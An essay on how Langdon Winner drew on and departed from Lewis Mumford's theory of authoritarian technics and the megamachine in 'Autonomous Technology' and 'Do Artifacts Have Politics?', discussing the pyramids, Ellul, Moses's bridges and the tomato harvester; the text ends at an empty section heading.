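# Langdon Winner's use of Lewis Mumford in "Autonomous Technology" and "Do Artifacts Have Politics?"

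## What did Mumford mean by authoritarian technics and the megamachine?

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) was an American writer on cities, architecture, art and machines. Lybeck, in *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford*, counts him among the last great American public intellectuals and notes that he often gets credit for founding the history of technology with *Technics and Civilization* (1934). The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up Mumford's ideas about technology and power in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and again in the essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), which quotes Mumford's main thesis. Winner kept much of Mumford's picture of large technical systems but rejected his account of where they come from.

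Mumford used *technics* to mean tools and machines together with the skills, habits and organisation that go with them. An army's technics, for example, include its drill as well as its artillery. Readers have often taken Mumford for a *technological determinist*, someone who believes that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society to fit. What he wrote about the present makes that reading somewhat understandable.

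### Two kinds of technics

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, an eight-page article in the journal *Technology and Culture*, Mumford (1964) defined democracy before discussing machines. He said that democracy places what all people have in common above anything an organisation, institution or group may claim for itself. He accepted that experts and institutions are useful, but held that final authority belongs to the whole, which only living human beings can express. He associated this principle with communal self-government, free communication between equals, open access to knowledge, protection against arbitrary outside control, and a personal sense of responsibility for what affects the community.

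Democracy in this sense is easiest to see in small groups whose members know one another. Large groups require something more abstract, and Mumford thought the trouble started there. He thought a centrally directed system reaches its highest mechanical efficiency when the people who work it "have no mind or purpose of their own". Much of the later argument depends on this definition of democracy. If democracy means self-direction by persons and small groups, an elected government can run an undemocratic technology, and a fair vote on a power station does not settle whether the power station is democratic.

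Mumford argued that two technologies have existed side by side since late Neolithic times in the Near East. One of them, democratic technics, is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy. It may use machines, as long as the craftsman or farmer actively directs them. It never produced anything colossal, but it spread widely, needed little and recovered quickly from disaster. Mumford argued that it fed and supported every historic culture, including the most oppressive. He described the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of fifth-century Athens as bearing no mark of the slave-driver's whip.

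Authoritarian technics is much younger. Mumford dated it to around the fourth millennium BC, when technical invention, astronomical observation and centralised political control came together under the new institution of kingship. An absolute ruler who claimed divine powers could unite thousands of people for purposes that no village would have chosen. Authoritarian technics drew on writing, mathematics, irrigation and canal-building, and relied on physical coercion, forced labour and slavery. Its great inventions were organisations of specialised, replaceable people: the work army, the military army and the bureaucracy. It also produced enough surplus food to support cities and a trained minority. Mumford supposed that this was why people at home tolerated and perhaps welcomed it.

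Authoritarian technics was powerful but unstable. Villages resisted absorption, and even Rome found it expedient to leave conquered peoples much local autonomy. Farming occupied some 90 per cent of the labour force, so mass organisation stayed mostly in the towns. One break in the chain of command could make the whole system collapse, and the myth of the god-king that held it together was irrational.

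Mumford argued that Western nations threw off absolute kings and in the same period rebuilt absolute rule inside their technology, with factory discipline as strict as that of the new drilled armies. In his account, automation removed the old system's worst weakness, its dependence on human parts who might disobey. By his own century, he argued, there was no longer a ruler at the centre whom citizens could confront or defy. Authority lay "in the system itself, invisible but omnipresent", and even the managers and scientists who built the organisation were caught in it.

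Mumford thought people accepted this because of what he called a "magnificent bribe". Modern authoritarian technics follows one democratic principle, that every member of society should share in its goods. It offers food, housing, fast transport, instant communication, medical care, entertainment and education on a scale that earlier elites hardly knew. In return, people must ask for nothing that the system does not supply, and must take what it does supply in the quantities it requires. Mumford said he would not belittle these goods, but he objected to the terms, under which anyone who opts for the system has no further choice.

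Mumford's remedy does not fit that last claim very well, because it presupposes that people can pick and choose among the system's products. He wanted to keep the real advantages of scientific technology and cut the system back until it left room for human alternatives. Authority would move from the "mechanical collective" to persons and self-governing groups, and variety would count for more than uniformity. He suggested redesigning cities for walkers, using leisure for skilled work that mass production makes unprofitable, and returning the initiative in childbirth to the mother. His symbol for this was the astronaut John Glenn, who took manual control of his capsule when its automatic controls malfunctioned. Mumford admitted that the subject was too big for his closing sentences, and he did not say who would cut the system back or through what institutions. He insisted that he was giving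 a warning, not a prediction.

### The pyramid as a machine

Two years later, in *The First Megamachine*, Mumford named the ancient organisation and examined one case closely. A megamachine is a society, or a large part of one, organised as a single machine whose parts are human beings. He meant the word machine literally. The nineteenth-century engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, roughly, as a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that works under human control to transmit motion and perform work. Mumford argued that a labour gang under orders meets this definition once discipline has reduced its members to their mechanical tasks. Archaeologists had overlooked the invention because its parts were people, who went home when the command structure dissolved and left no wreckage.

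Mumford's example was the Great Pyramid at Giza. It is 481.4 feet high and 755 feet along each side of the base, and the sides differ in length by only 7.9 inches. By his account, some of its long joints are true to one ten-thousandth of an inch. A single slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. The builders had levers, ramps, sledges, stone tools and some copper, but no wheel, pulley or screw, and this pyramid came only about three hundred years after the first small stepped one. Mumford concluded that only a machine could have done such work and that the machine must have been social. He estimated that it consisted of a hundred thousand men and produced roughly 10,000 horsepower. By his figures, Egypt then had four or five million people, so the pyramid took about one in every forty or fifty of them each year.

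Specialised craftsmen did the skilled work, and labourers drafted from the farms every three months did the hauling. Some gangs left their names, such as "Boat Gang" and "Vigorous Gang", in red ochre on the blocks of an earlier pyramid. Mumford thought these men would have felt at home on an assembly line.

A king could not speak directly to a hundred thousand workers, so the megamachine needed what Mumford called a transmission gear, made up of a priesthood and a bureaucracy. The priests organised knowledge. They kept the calendar, watched the stars and interpreted omens, and they held a monopoly on this knowledge because a public able to check their work would have caught their mistakes. The bureaucracy carried orders and was not supposed to originate any. Its scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses passed down the king's commands unaltered, collected the taxes that paid for the work,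 and rounded up the workers.

The army was a parallel machine made of the same kind of parts, and Mumford thought it probably came first. In "Mind Over Matter", a review of the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* in The New Republic, Stanley Kauffmann picked out Mumford's italicised claim that armies carried the standard model of the megamachine from one culture to the next.

Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, argued that the megamachine's one lasting legacy was the "myth" of the title, the belief that the machine is by nature irresistible and, provided nobody opposes it, ultimately beneficial. Mumford (1970), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, matched the modern megamachine's parts to the ancient one's. The wartime American president corresponded to the king, a secret enclave of scientists to the priesthood, and reactors, rockets, superhighways and skyscrapers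 to the pyramids. This comparison is slightly at odds with his 1964 claim that no visible person is in command any longer. He also stressed that the modern megamachine differs in having partly replaced punishments with rewards, "or seeming rewards", which is the magnificent bribe again.

### What causes what

In Mumford's account of the ancient megamachine, authority came before machinery. A hunting chieftain who exacted tribute by force formed a coalition with the keepers of an important shrine, and this produced divine kingship. Mumford wrote in 1967 that weapons alone would not have sufficed, because concentrating so much labour required the awed submission of the whole community. The king then assembled people into a machine, at first without any new mechanical aids, and the success of its works confirmed his power. Mumford identified "the king, or rather kingship," as the prime mover.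 By 1970 he gave weapons a larger role and traced the megamachine to the same armed minority that had invented organised war, but he still put authority first.

In the prologue to the first volume, Mumford wrote that Karl Marx was wrong to give the material instruments of production the directing role in human development. Mumford argued that tools could not develop far without earlier and more important inventions in ritual, language and social organisation. In the 1964 essay he said that the compulsions at work in modern technics are older than the wheel, and he denied that the danger to democracy comes from any particular discovery or electronic invention.

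Swer (2004) gives the fullest defence of this reading in *Technics and (para)praxis*, arguing that Mumford built his theory of technology on a revised version of Freud's theory of the mind. In this theory, people have a will to power, a drive to control and order their surroundings. While a will to live and grow governs that drive, it produces useful and humane technics. When the will to live and grow no longer governs it, the will to power has no limit and produces authoritarian technics. The two kinds of technics therefore differ less in their equipment than in the collective mind that devises and runs it. Swer calls this position technological voluntarism, the opposite of determinism, and rejects Samuel Florman's and Günter Ropohl's classification of Mumford as a determinist.

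This seems right as an account of origins, but it fits less well with what Mumford says about a system already in operation. He wrote in 1966 that the megamachine's constructive side could not function without its coercive side. He added that such machines had to operate on a big scale or not at all, because no bureaucracy could govern a thousand small workshops, each with its own customs and pride. These claims concern what a technical arrangement requires, regardless of who wants it. His 1964 essay goes further, describing a modern system that traps its own managers and keeps them extending it. So Mumford held that a will to power leads people to build the machine, and that the machine, once built, requires obedience and strengthens that will. Winner's later objections concern the first of these two claims.

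Mumford's remedy also assumes that minds made the megamachine, so that a change of mind should unmake it. In 1970 he recommended "quiet acts of mental and physical withdrawal" as a beginning. The historian Rosalind Williams replied, as Swer reports, that the myths behind authoritarian systems may be empty, but the systems themselves are real. Swer answers that withdrawal was only the first step towards a new shared picture of the world, and that even an inherently authoritarian system loses its influence once people withhold the consent it depends on. Williams's argument is stronger, and Mumford's own idea of the bribe supports it, because people who get their food, medicine and wages from a system have reason to keep it running long after they stop believing in it.

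### How good is the history?

A historian sharply criticised the second volume in The New York Review of Books in November 1970. The reviewer took Mumford to be arguing that humanity made an intellectual mistake in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when it gave up a mixed, "organic" technology and way of knowing for the rigours of Descartes and Galileo. "As a historical statement it is nonsense," the reviewer wrote. The reviewer allowed that the preindustrial world may have built better communities, but argued that it never looked capable of abolishing famine, acute poverty or early death on a large scale. There were famines from India to Spain as late as 1867–70. On this view, people can worry about having too much technology because technology has met their basic needs.

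The reviewer also thought that Mumford misplaced the blame, because the size, direction and use of technical resources are social and political decisions that more humility among scientists would not change much. Still, the reviewer called the book welcome and worth reading, and praised its attack on the assumption that only what can be measured counts as knowledge.

In Mumford's defence, he had conceded in 1964 that the goods were real and that he wanted to preserve them. The famines therefore do not refute him outright, but they do mean that cutting the system back would do more harm. Swer goes further, arguing that Mumford meant his books as a kind of psychoanalysis for a whole civilisation rather than as history proper. On this reading, the books recover old traumas and forgotten possibilities without proposing to restore any past age. This answers the charge of nostalgia, but Mumford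 still needs the history to be accurate, because a diagnosis depends on a true case history and he offered the pyramids as evidence that the megamachine had existed.

Later excavation at Giza contradicts some of Mumford's details. The figure of a hundred thousand workers goes back to what guides told Herodotus in the fifth century BC, and Hawass and Lehner (1997), in *Builders of the Pyramids*, put recent estimates nearer 20,000. At Mumford's ratio of workers to horsepower, that makes a machine of about 2,000 horsepower. The archaeologist Mark Lehner found the builders' town, and Harvard Magazine's *Who Built the Pyramids?* (2003) describes the finds. The workers were not slaves, at least in the modern sense. Their gangs had names like "Friends of Khufu" and "Drunkards of Menkaure", which suggests they had not been stripped of all personality. The bakeries, a good part of this supposed machine,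 mostly repeated the ordinary household method of making bread many times over.

The outline of Mumford's account has held up better. *The Lost City of the Pyramids*, by AERA, the organisation that excavated the town, describes a settlement that the crown built for this work, where labourers, craftsmen, managers and administrators all contributed directly or indirectly to one royal tomb. Part of it consists of long galleries on a formal grid, which probably housed a rotating workforce of several thousand. Mumford had described drafted farmers and skilled craftsmen at Giza, so the absence of a slave army weakens what he says about slavery in general more than his account of the pyramid. Harvard Magazine reports that Lehner's interest shifted from how the Egyptians built the pyramids to "how the pyramids built Egypt". That is close to Mumford's idea that such works confirmed the power of those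 who ordered them, though it gives the works a larger part in making the state than he did.

The food remains at Giza raise a different difficulty for Mumford's contrast between an ancient megamachine that ran on punishment and a modern one that runs largely on rewards. The excavators found bones from enough cattle, sheep and goats to feed several thousand people, even if they ate meat every day, and much of the beef came from young males, the best available. The crown appears to have been using rewards already.

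## What did "Autonomous Technology" take from Mumford, and what did it reject?

Winner studied political theory at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s, and in the preface to *Autonomous Technology* he traces the book to what he saw there. Its leaders had defined the university as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. In December 1964 Mario Savio, a student leader of the Free Speech Movement, which campaigned for students' political rights on campus, told a crowd on the steps of Sproul Hall that the machine had become odious and that they must throw their bodies on its gears to stop it. The speech gave Winner his first glimpse of his subject and left him with the contradiction that people must sometimes fight institutions they are fond of.

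Mumford's essay on authoritarian technics appeared that year, as did the English translation of *The Technological Society* by the French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul. Students at Berkeley hardly needed to read either work to think of a large institution as a machine with people for parts. A resemblance between Winner and Mumford is therefore weak evidence that Winner learned from Mumford.

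Winner uses *autonomous technology* to name the belief that technology is out of human control and follows its own course. He calls the idea bizarre on its surface and asks why so many level-headed people hold it.

### From "Who governs?" to "What governs?"

Political scientists usually asked who governs. Winner noted that liberals and Marxists disagreed about the answer but agreed on the question. He accepted that it was important but also asked what governs, meaning the conditions that an advanced technological society has to meet. He asked whether these conditions prevail no matter what sort of people hold office.

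Winner found the beginnings of an answer in seven books, by Oswald Spengler, Friedrich Georg Juenger, Karl Jaspers, Mumford, Herbert Marcuse, Siegfried Giedion and Ellul. Mumford's was *The Myth of the Machine*. Winner thought the seven shared an "inchoate theory", and he set out to clarify and extend it. He declined to compare the writers or trace their influences, because he found the differences between Marcuse, Ellul and Mumford too obvious to dwell on. As a result, a reader of *Autonomous Technology* often cannot tell which of the seven supplied a given idea.

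Some of the theory in "Autonomous Technology" looks much like Mumford's. Winner divides technology into apparatus (physical devices), technique (skills and procedures) and organisation (such as factories, armies and bureaucracies). He adds networks, which join people and apparatus over great distances. Together these cover roughly what Mumford meant by technics. Winner argues that large systems need hierarchy and, usually, central control. He also complains that people still talk about such systems as if an army were like an egg beater. He argues that this ordinary idea of a tool is misleading because the tools now include "persons as functioning parts". Mumford had said much the same about the gangs that built the pyramids.

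On these points, though, Winner tends to credit other people. He shares Mumford's worry that the failure of one important link can stop a whole system or throw it into confusion, as happened in the 1965 blackout on the American east coast. Winner calls this *apraxia*, after the medical term for an inability to make coordinated movements, and takes the idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen. He draws on Marcuse for the idea that material comfort wins obedience, which Mumford called the magnificent bribe.

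"Autonomous Technology" hardly uses the word *megamachine*. Winner puts it in quotation marks in his introduction, where he reports Mumford's warning that the West must return to a humane tradition of science and technology. It appears again when he quotes the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who feared that the science of systems he had helped found was becoming one more way to shape people into Mumford's "mega-machine". Winner summarizes the distinction between two kinds of technics in a few sentences, calling them *authoritarian megatechnics* and *democratic polytechnics*, and his notes to that passage cite Mumford's books of 1956, 1967 and 1970. In the first four chapters he cites four of Mumford's books, but not the 1964 essay he quoted three years later.

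### What Winner refused

Winner discusses Mumford at most length in a chapter on why technology seems to grow without limit, where he rejects Mumford's explanation. He groups Mumford with writers who blame a flaw in human nature. On Winner's reading, Mumford holds that greed and the craving for power have disrupted Western culture since the Egyptians, and that choosing megatechnics over polytechnics means choosing evil over good.

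Winner objected that stone-age relics and cave paintings are too fragmentary to settle what the earliest people did, let alone what human nature is. Anthropologists find many different traits, which cultures encourage or suppress, and many peoples have lived without any urge towards unlimited technical action. He took Mumford's claim that human beings made minds before they made tools as largely a moral corrective for readers who thought too highly of tools.

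This criticism damages Mumford's account of prehistory more than his account of later history. A reader can accept his description of how kings organised the megamachine without any theory of the human essence. Winner does not take up that description, and he had a reason to look elsewhere, because his own theory does not depend on anyone having bad motives. He thought that technologies begin in intelligence, inventiveness and concern, and that these qualities lose their influence once the technology works.

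Winner also gave up the machine as an image, because clockwork and cogwheels no longer described much of science or industry in an age of transistors, plastics and quantum physics. He observed that Mumford himself had shifted his emphasis to the "Power Complex". Winner preferred to speak of large, complex networks that depend on one another. Mumford's machine works under somebody's control, and its orders start somewhere. The drawback of Winner's image is that the source of an order is harder to find in such networks, even though he insists that most of them still have a centre.

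Winner found Mumford's proposed remedy, a return to small-scale technics and craftsmanship, "not convincing", because the world that supported the crafts and gave them meaning has vanished. A revival might add some things to the existing stock of technology without changing what matters in it. This is a little unfair to the Mumford of 1964, who wanted to cut the system back rather than abandon it. Winner's better objection, which applies to that version too, is that existing technologies already occupy the space and use the resources, so anyone who wants different ones has to deal with them first.

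Winner thought small-scale production was possible. He remarks that one could always cook aluminium in the vacant lot next door, but that it would cost enormously more by the usual accounting of inputs and outputs. He thought industrial societies were far from willing to question that accounting.

### How a system governs

Winner called his own theory *technological politics*. He argued that large technical systems govern much of human life in a fairly literal sense, by setting rules that people have to follow. A modern system's devices, skills and organisation all depend on one another. The devices and skills work only if many people arrive at a set time and do a set task by a set method. Most people comply because the job is their living. At home they depend on similar systems for food, transport and news, and have no ready alternative. Since one failure can stop everything, keeping the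 system running comes to look like a moral duty, and tampering by outsiders looks malicious. Winner thought that by this stage "use" and "control" no longer describe what most people do with technology.

He gives one case in which even a head of state could not control events. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise under the Schlieffen plan for a war on two fronts. One army corps out of forty needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, on a timetable that fixed how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Later that day news from London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west, and Moltke replied that it could not be done.

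Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, and he reports her evidence that the Germans could have stopped the plan. He answers that this was no comfort to the Kaiser, who knew how to start the plan but not how to stop it. But the evidence matters a good deal for the theory. If the trains could have turned round, then a general's claim about what they required governed Germany that day, which reopens the question of who governs.

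### Reverse adaptation

Winner thought that in large systems people often adjust their ends to fit the means they have, which he called *reverse adaptation*. People like to think that they choose an end first, then pick a tool and judge the result by that end.

Winner's best example is the standardised test. Education is the end, and the test is supposed to show how well schools achieve it. But a computer can score only what a student can record by pencilling in squares on a sheet during a four-hour examination, and students and teachers learn what earns marks. Winner wrote that American high-school seniors commonly spent most of their time practising for the College Entrance Examination Board's tests. Those tests did not require writing, and people had begun to worry that pupils could no longer write. A Board official said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the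 Board tested it. A good education had come to mean, in part, whatever the test could detect. The teachers' warning also suggests a limit to the argument, because it implies that an identifiable body could have corrected much of the problem by changing the examination.

Winner extends the idea to whole industries. A large enterprise is vulnerable because it depends on customers, suppliers and legislators it does not control. Drawing on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, he describes how firms escape the market by taking over their suppliers or outlets, by growing large enough to set prices, or by signing long contracts. Railways, oil companies and utilities have also gained control of the agencies meant to regulate them. At that point the enterprise plans the public's wants too. Winner notes that such an arrangement is irrational if rationality means fitting means to ends, but highly rational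 if it means ordering the parts effectively.

Mumford's idea of a bribe came close to reverse adaptation, but he was describing a bargain in which people still know what they gave up, whereas in reverse adaptation they have stopped wanting it.

### Technology as legislation

In his last chapter Winner contrasts two ways of treating technology as a political problem. Environmental campaigners, consumer advocates and people who assess new technologies think that technology needs legislation, and they mostly ask about risks and costs and who should bear them. Winner thinks that technology is itself a form of legislation. Like a law, a technical system sets terms on which people have to live, before anyone asks whether a particular use of it is good or bad. He compares new technologies to additions to a constitution, made without public debate.

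From this he drew the principle that different ideas of social and political life "entail different technologies for their realization". People can build systems of energy, transport and information that suit self-governing citizens, or they can, perhaps unwittingly, build ones that do not and then wonder what went wrong.

This is close to Mumford's distinction in some ways. Both men denied that one technology serves every kind of society equally well, and both cared whether the people who live with a technology can direct it. Winner sketches rules for better technology that would suit democratic technics very well. Non-experts should be able to understand a technology, the people it affects should help design and run it, and it should be easy to change. The more dependence it creates, the worse it is. He offers them a little sheepishly, as what readers expect at the end of such a book, but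 says he is convinced they point to a new beginning.

Mumford divided technology into two kinds, while Winner thought political ideas and technical forms could be matched in almost endless ways, so smallness is no longer the main test. In principle, a large system could pass if its users could understand and alter it, although what Winner says elsewhere about hierarchy in large networks makes this hard to imagine.

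Winner's principle also starts from political ideas and moves to the technologies that would realise them. This puts him closer to Mumford's view that purposes come first than his attack on the flaw in human nature would suggest. The important difference is that Winner thought people could build an undemocratic system "unwittingly", whereas Mumford thought somebody had wanted power.

### What happened to the rulers?

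Mumford named the offices that ruled the megamachine, ancient and modern. Winner knew that asking "What governs?" risks losing sight of them. He quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, who wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Winner replies that such criticisms make a great deal of sense and that his own approach is one-sided. He also saw that the guilty could use the idea of runaway technology to excuse themselves. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered it as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes, and Winner rejects that excuse.

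Winner's main answer is that society is sleepwalking. He writes that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" marks technological politics on the left, right and centre. He compares how people now handle technology to how the American founders would have handled their constitution if they had slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787. Strict determinism holds that nobody could have chosen otherwise, whereas Winner's view allows that people could start to choose deliberately.

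This rescues choice, but it does not really bring back the rulers, because some of those involved, such as the companies that captured their regulators, knew what they wanted. Winner obscures such people when he writes that a system may "decide" to look for political cures for its problems, since executives and lobbyists did the deciding. He defends this wording as a description of how the whole aggregate behaves. Elsewhere he suspects that owners and financiers still set limits on the experts who run large corporations, but he leaves the matter open. Mumford's list of offices is crude, but citizens can at least use it to identify whom to question. In 1964, however, Mumford saw no ruler left to question, and Winner's theory develops that side of his thought.

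### Unplugging things to see what they do

Winner proposed what he called *epistemological Luddism* for people who use technology without thinking about it. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Winner instead suggested that people dismantle or disconnect a technology for a time to learn what it does for them and to them. A group might agree to give up the car, the television or the telephone, and note the habits and discomforts this reveals. The members could then decide whether to take the device back and on what terms. Mumford had also recommended quiet withdrawal, but as the beginning of a change of mind, while Winner wanted to use it to gather evidence about the technology.

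The method seems sensible for a television, but Winner then says that the best experiments would come from refusing to repair large systems as they break down, including water, power and sewers. Two pages earlier he had said that he would not advocate anything that endangered life or safety. By his own account of apraxia, letting the water supply fail would endanger them.

### Ellul's share

Winner says that his notion of autonomous technology comes "most directly" from Ellul. Ellul used *technique* to mean the whole body of rational and absolutely efficient methods in every field of activity, and he thought it had come to follow only its own laws. When Winner explains how ends become empty phrases while means grow more powerful, he follows Ellul closely and doesn't draw on Mumford. He closes with a long passage in which Ellul argues that people no longer choose between techniques and merely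 register which one is most efficient. Mars Hill Audio's *Book excerpt* also names Ellul and the sociologist Robert K. Merton among those who had noticed technique turning means into ends.

Winner criticizes Ellul as the most notorious of the reductionists, a writer who stretched technique to cover everything from skyscrapers to roller skating and made arguments that nothing could refute. Ellul also proposed no second kind of technology. In his view, a society can accept or reject technique, but once it accepts, it must obey. The principle that different politics need different technologies can hardly have come from Ellul.

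Winner does not credit Mumford with it, though Mumford is the obvious candidate. In that part of the book he points to political theorists such as Hannah Arendt, Sheldon Wolin and Carole Pateman, and to experiments in workers' self-management and alternative technology. Judging by the 1977 text, most of the account of what goes wrong came from Ellul, and some of it from Marcuse. Mumford supplied a contrast between two kinds of technics, which Winner summarised, criticised and then partly rebuilt on other grounds.

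### Reception

Victor Ferkiss of Georgetown University, whose *Technological Man* Winner had cited, reviewed *Autonomous Technology* for the *American Political Science Review* in 1978. Jay Van Hook reviewed it that year in a religious journal, the *Reformed Journal*, alongside Egbert Schuurman's *Reflections on the Technological Society*. The writer Evgeny Morozov later recommended the book on the website Five Books as a survey of thinkers from Marx to Mumford. He praised Winner for insisting that technology is a political matter, and for treating it as neither a collection of gadgets nor a kind of magic. The book is more than a survey, since Winner set out to build a theory from these thinkers and said that he would not summarise them.

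## How did "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" rework Mumford's distinction?

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980), published three years after *Autonomous Technology*, opens with Mumford's two kinds of technics. Winner asks whether machines and structures can embody particular forms of power and authority, and he credits Mumford's 1964 article with the "classic statement" of one version of the idea. He says the thesis is central to Mumford's work on cities, architecture and technics, but notes that others shared it. Peter Kropotkin and William Morris had voiced similar worries in the nineteenth century, and opponents of nuclear power had recently based their case on much the same contrast. The environmentalist Denis Hayes had written that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state.

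Winner then doesn't mention Mumford for about half the essay. He returns to him once, when he reaches the claim that some technologies are political by their very nature, which he says is what is at stake in Mumford's talk of two traditions. The essay never uses the word *megamachine* or cites any of the books in which Mumford developed the idea.

Winner defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. By technologies he means pieces or systems of hardware of a specific kind, and he sets aside broader ideas such as Ellul's *technique*. This is much narrower than Mumford's technics, which includes the drill and chain of command of a gang of pyramid builders. Obedience is therefore already part of what Mumford calls authoritarian technics. Because Winner limits technology to hardware, he has to show that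 a machine is linked to a form of authority.

### Designs that settle a dispute

In Winner's first kind of case, the design or arrangement of a device settles an issue in a particular community. His best-known example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's public works, specified them so that twelve-foot buses could not pass, which kept poor and Black passengers off the roads to Jones Beach. In another example, Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines in the mid-1880s. The machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, but unskilled men could work them, and McCormick was fighting the skilled moulders' union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

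In both stories, a person Winner can name seeks power over someone else. *Autonomous Technology* tended to lose sight of such rulers when it described networks, and here Winner brings them back. But he did not want his argument to depend on deliberate schemes. He also cited the buses, pavements and plumbing that had shut disabled people out of public life, mostly through long neglect, and then a mechanical tomato harvester.

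Researchers at the University of California had worked on the mechanical tomato harvester since the late 1940s. Hand-pickers went through a field three or four times, taking only the ripe fruit each time. The harvester goes through once, cutting the plants off at the ground and shaking the fruit loose. The newer models Winner describes also sort the fruit electronically into gondolas that hold up to twenty-five tons. Because the machine handles the fruit roughly, researchers also bred sturdier tomatoes, which were less tasty.

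The tomato harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000. If that saving excludes the purchase price, a grower had to harvest roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons to recover it. Few small growers could expect to harvest that much. The number of tomato growers fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, while the harvest grew substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

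Nobody seems to have planned the tomato industry's concentration. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, cleared the developers of the machine and the hard tomato of any wish to bring it about. Winner blames a long-standing pattern in which science, invention and corporate profit reinforced one another, and in which public agricultural colleges tended to serve large firms. He compares it to a stacked deck. California Rural Legal Assistance sued the university for spending tax money on research that helped a few private interests at the expense of farmworkers, small farmers and consumers. The university replied that accepting the charge would require it to give up all research with any potential practical use.

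The tomato harvester only partly fits Winner's category of flexible technologies. He says its size and cost make it "compatible only with" highly concentrated tomato growing, which makes it sound political by nature. Yet he also says that all his early examples, including the harvester, are fairly flexible, and that people could have built or placed a similar device with very different results. Both descriptions are partly right. The price shuts out small growers only if each has to buy a machine, and a co-operative could have shared one. But the pickers would have lost their work whoever owned it.

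Winner separates the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features. The electronic sorter changed the harvester's effects on wealth and power after the basic machine existed. He also cites the historian David Noble's comparison of two systems for automating machine tools. The systems had similar components, but the choice between them affected how much power managers and workers had on the shop floor. Winner argues that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit soon fix their choices in place.

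### Technologies that bring a form of authority with them

Winner returns to Mumford when he considers what he calls *inherently political technologies*. These offer no such flexibility, so choosing them means choosing a form of political life.

Friedrich Engels made the argument forcefully in "On Authority", an 1872 essay against the anarchists. He asked them to suppose that a revolution had removed the capitalists and the workers owned the mills. Cotton would still have to pass through several operations in different rooms, and the hours would still depend on the steam engine. The workers would have to keep those hours and obey whoever ran the operation, or production would stop. Engels said much the same of railways and ships. Winner notes that Marx took a different view in *Capital*, where he expected mechanisation to make the old factory hierarchy obsolete.

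The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example. He argues that it is so lethal that any government that owns it needs a rigid, centralised chain of command, closed to anything that might make the bomb unpredictable. A democracy with the bomb must try to keep the habits of that command from spreading into the rest of its politics.

Winner draws his evidence about ordinary industry from the historian Alfred Chandler, whose *The Visible Hand* (1977) traces the first administrative hierarchies in American business to the railways. The railways had to move goods safely and regularly over a large area and keep their engines, track and stations in repair. This took local managers, and senior managers to supervise and coordinate them. Most small family firms, the usual form of business until then, could not do this.

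### Mumford's contrast, divided

Winner complains that writers on this subject often leave unclear what they are claiming, so he draws two distinctions. The first is between technologies that *require* a social arrangement, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels, and those that are only *strongly compatible* with one. The second is between arrangements *internal* to the system, among the people who run it, and those *external* to it, in the surrounding society. He does not set this out as a table, but his examples fit roughly as follows.

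| | Internal to the system | External to the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | Engels on mills, railways and ships; the atom bomb's chain of command; Chandler on railway managers | Hayes on nuclear power and the totalitarian state |
| **Strongly compatible** | Winner's cautious reading of Chandler, that large systems suit central management | Solar power and self-governing communities |

Plutonium is harder to classify. Some people proposed recycling it from reactors as fuel when uranium ran short, and terrorists or criminals might then try to steal it. Drawing on a legal study by Russell Ayres, Winner expected governments to respond with background checks, covert surveillance, wiretaps, informers and perhaps martial law, affecting ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. In a note on the two distinctions in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999)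 classes nuclear energy as required and internal. That leaves out Winner's main worry, that the need to guard the material would spread from the plant to the country.

Winner also doubted that the internal arrangements of ordinary businesses leave the rest of society unaffected. Americans had long accepted that democracy does not extend into the factory. But a study by Leonard Silk and David Vogel found business leaders impatient with "one man, one vote" and inclined to treat the firm as a model for the rest of society. Winner admitted that such findings are far from conclusive. Executives also have reasons to like that model that are unrelated to the machinery they manage.

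Mumford's thesis does not fit into any one square. His claim that the megamachine could not work without coercion belongs at the top left. His warning about modern technics belongs on the right because it concerns the whole society, and at his gloomiest he writes as if the loss of self-government were unavoidable. Democratic technics is by definition directed by its users, but Mumford conceded that it also fed oppressive societies. An Egyptian farmer could control his own plough and still live under a pharaoh. On Mumford's evidence, small-scale technology is at most compatible with a democratic society.

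Winner came to a similar view of solar power. Its supporters argued that spreading solar equipment widely makes more sense than building large central plants, and that local communities can understand and control the equipment. He thought the results would depend on the particular hardware and institutions, and that people might yet "turn this silk purse into a sow's ear". But he called supporters of nuclear power "dead wrong" for thinking that better design could cure its social effects.

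The division makes Mumford's contrast easier to check. Someone can accept that a reactor's control room needs a chain of command but deny that the country around it needs a police state, and the two claims require different evidence. The division also allows for mixed cases, since one part of a transport system may be flexible and another inflexible.

But Winner also loses part of Mumford's argument. He makes no further use of the half of the quoted sentence that compares how powerful and how lasting the two technologies are. Mumford was also interested in the combined effect of armies, bureaucracies, factories and consumer goods. People who examine these one device at a time may find each one flexible and still be unable to refuse the whole. *Autonomous Technology* captured this better in its account of interlocking systems.

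### From "usually" to "must"

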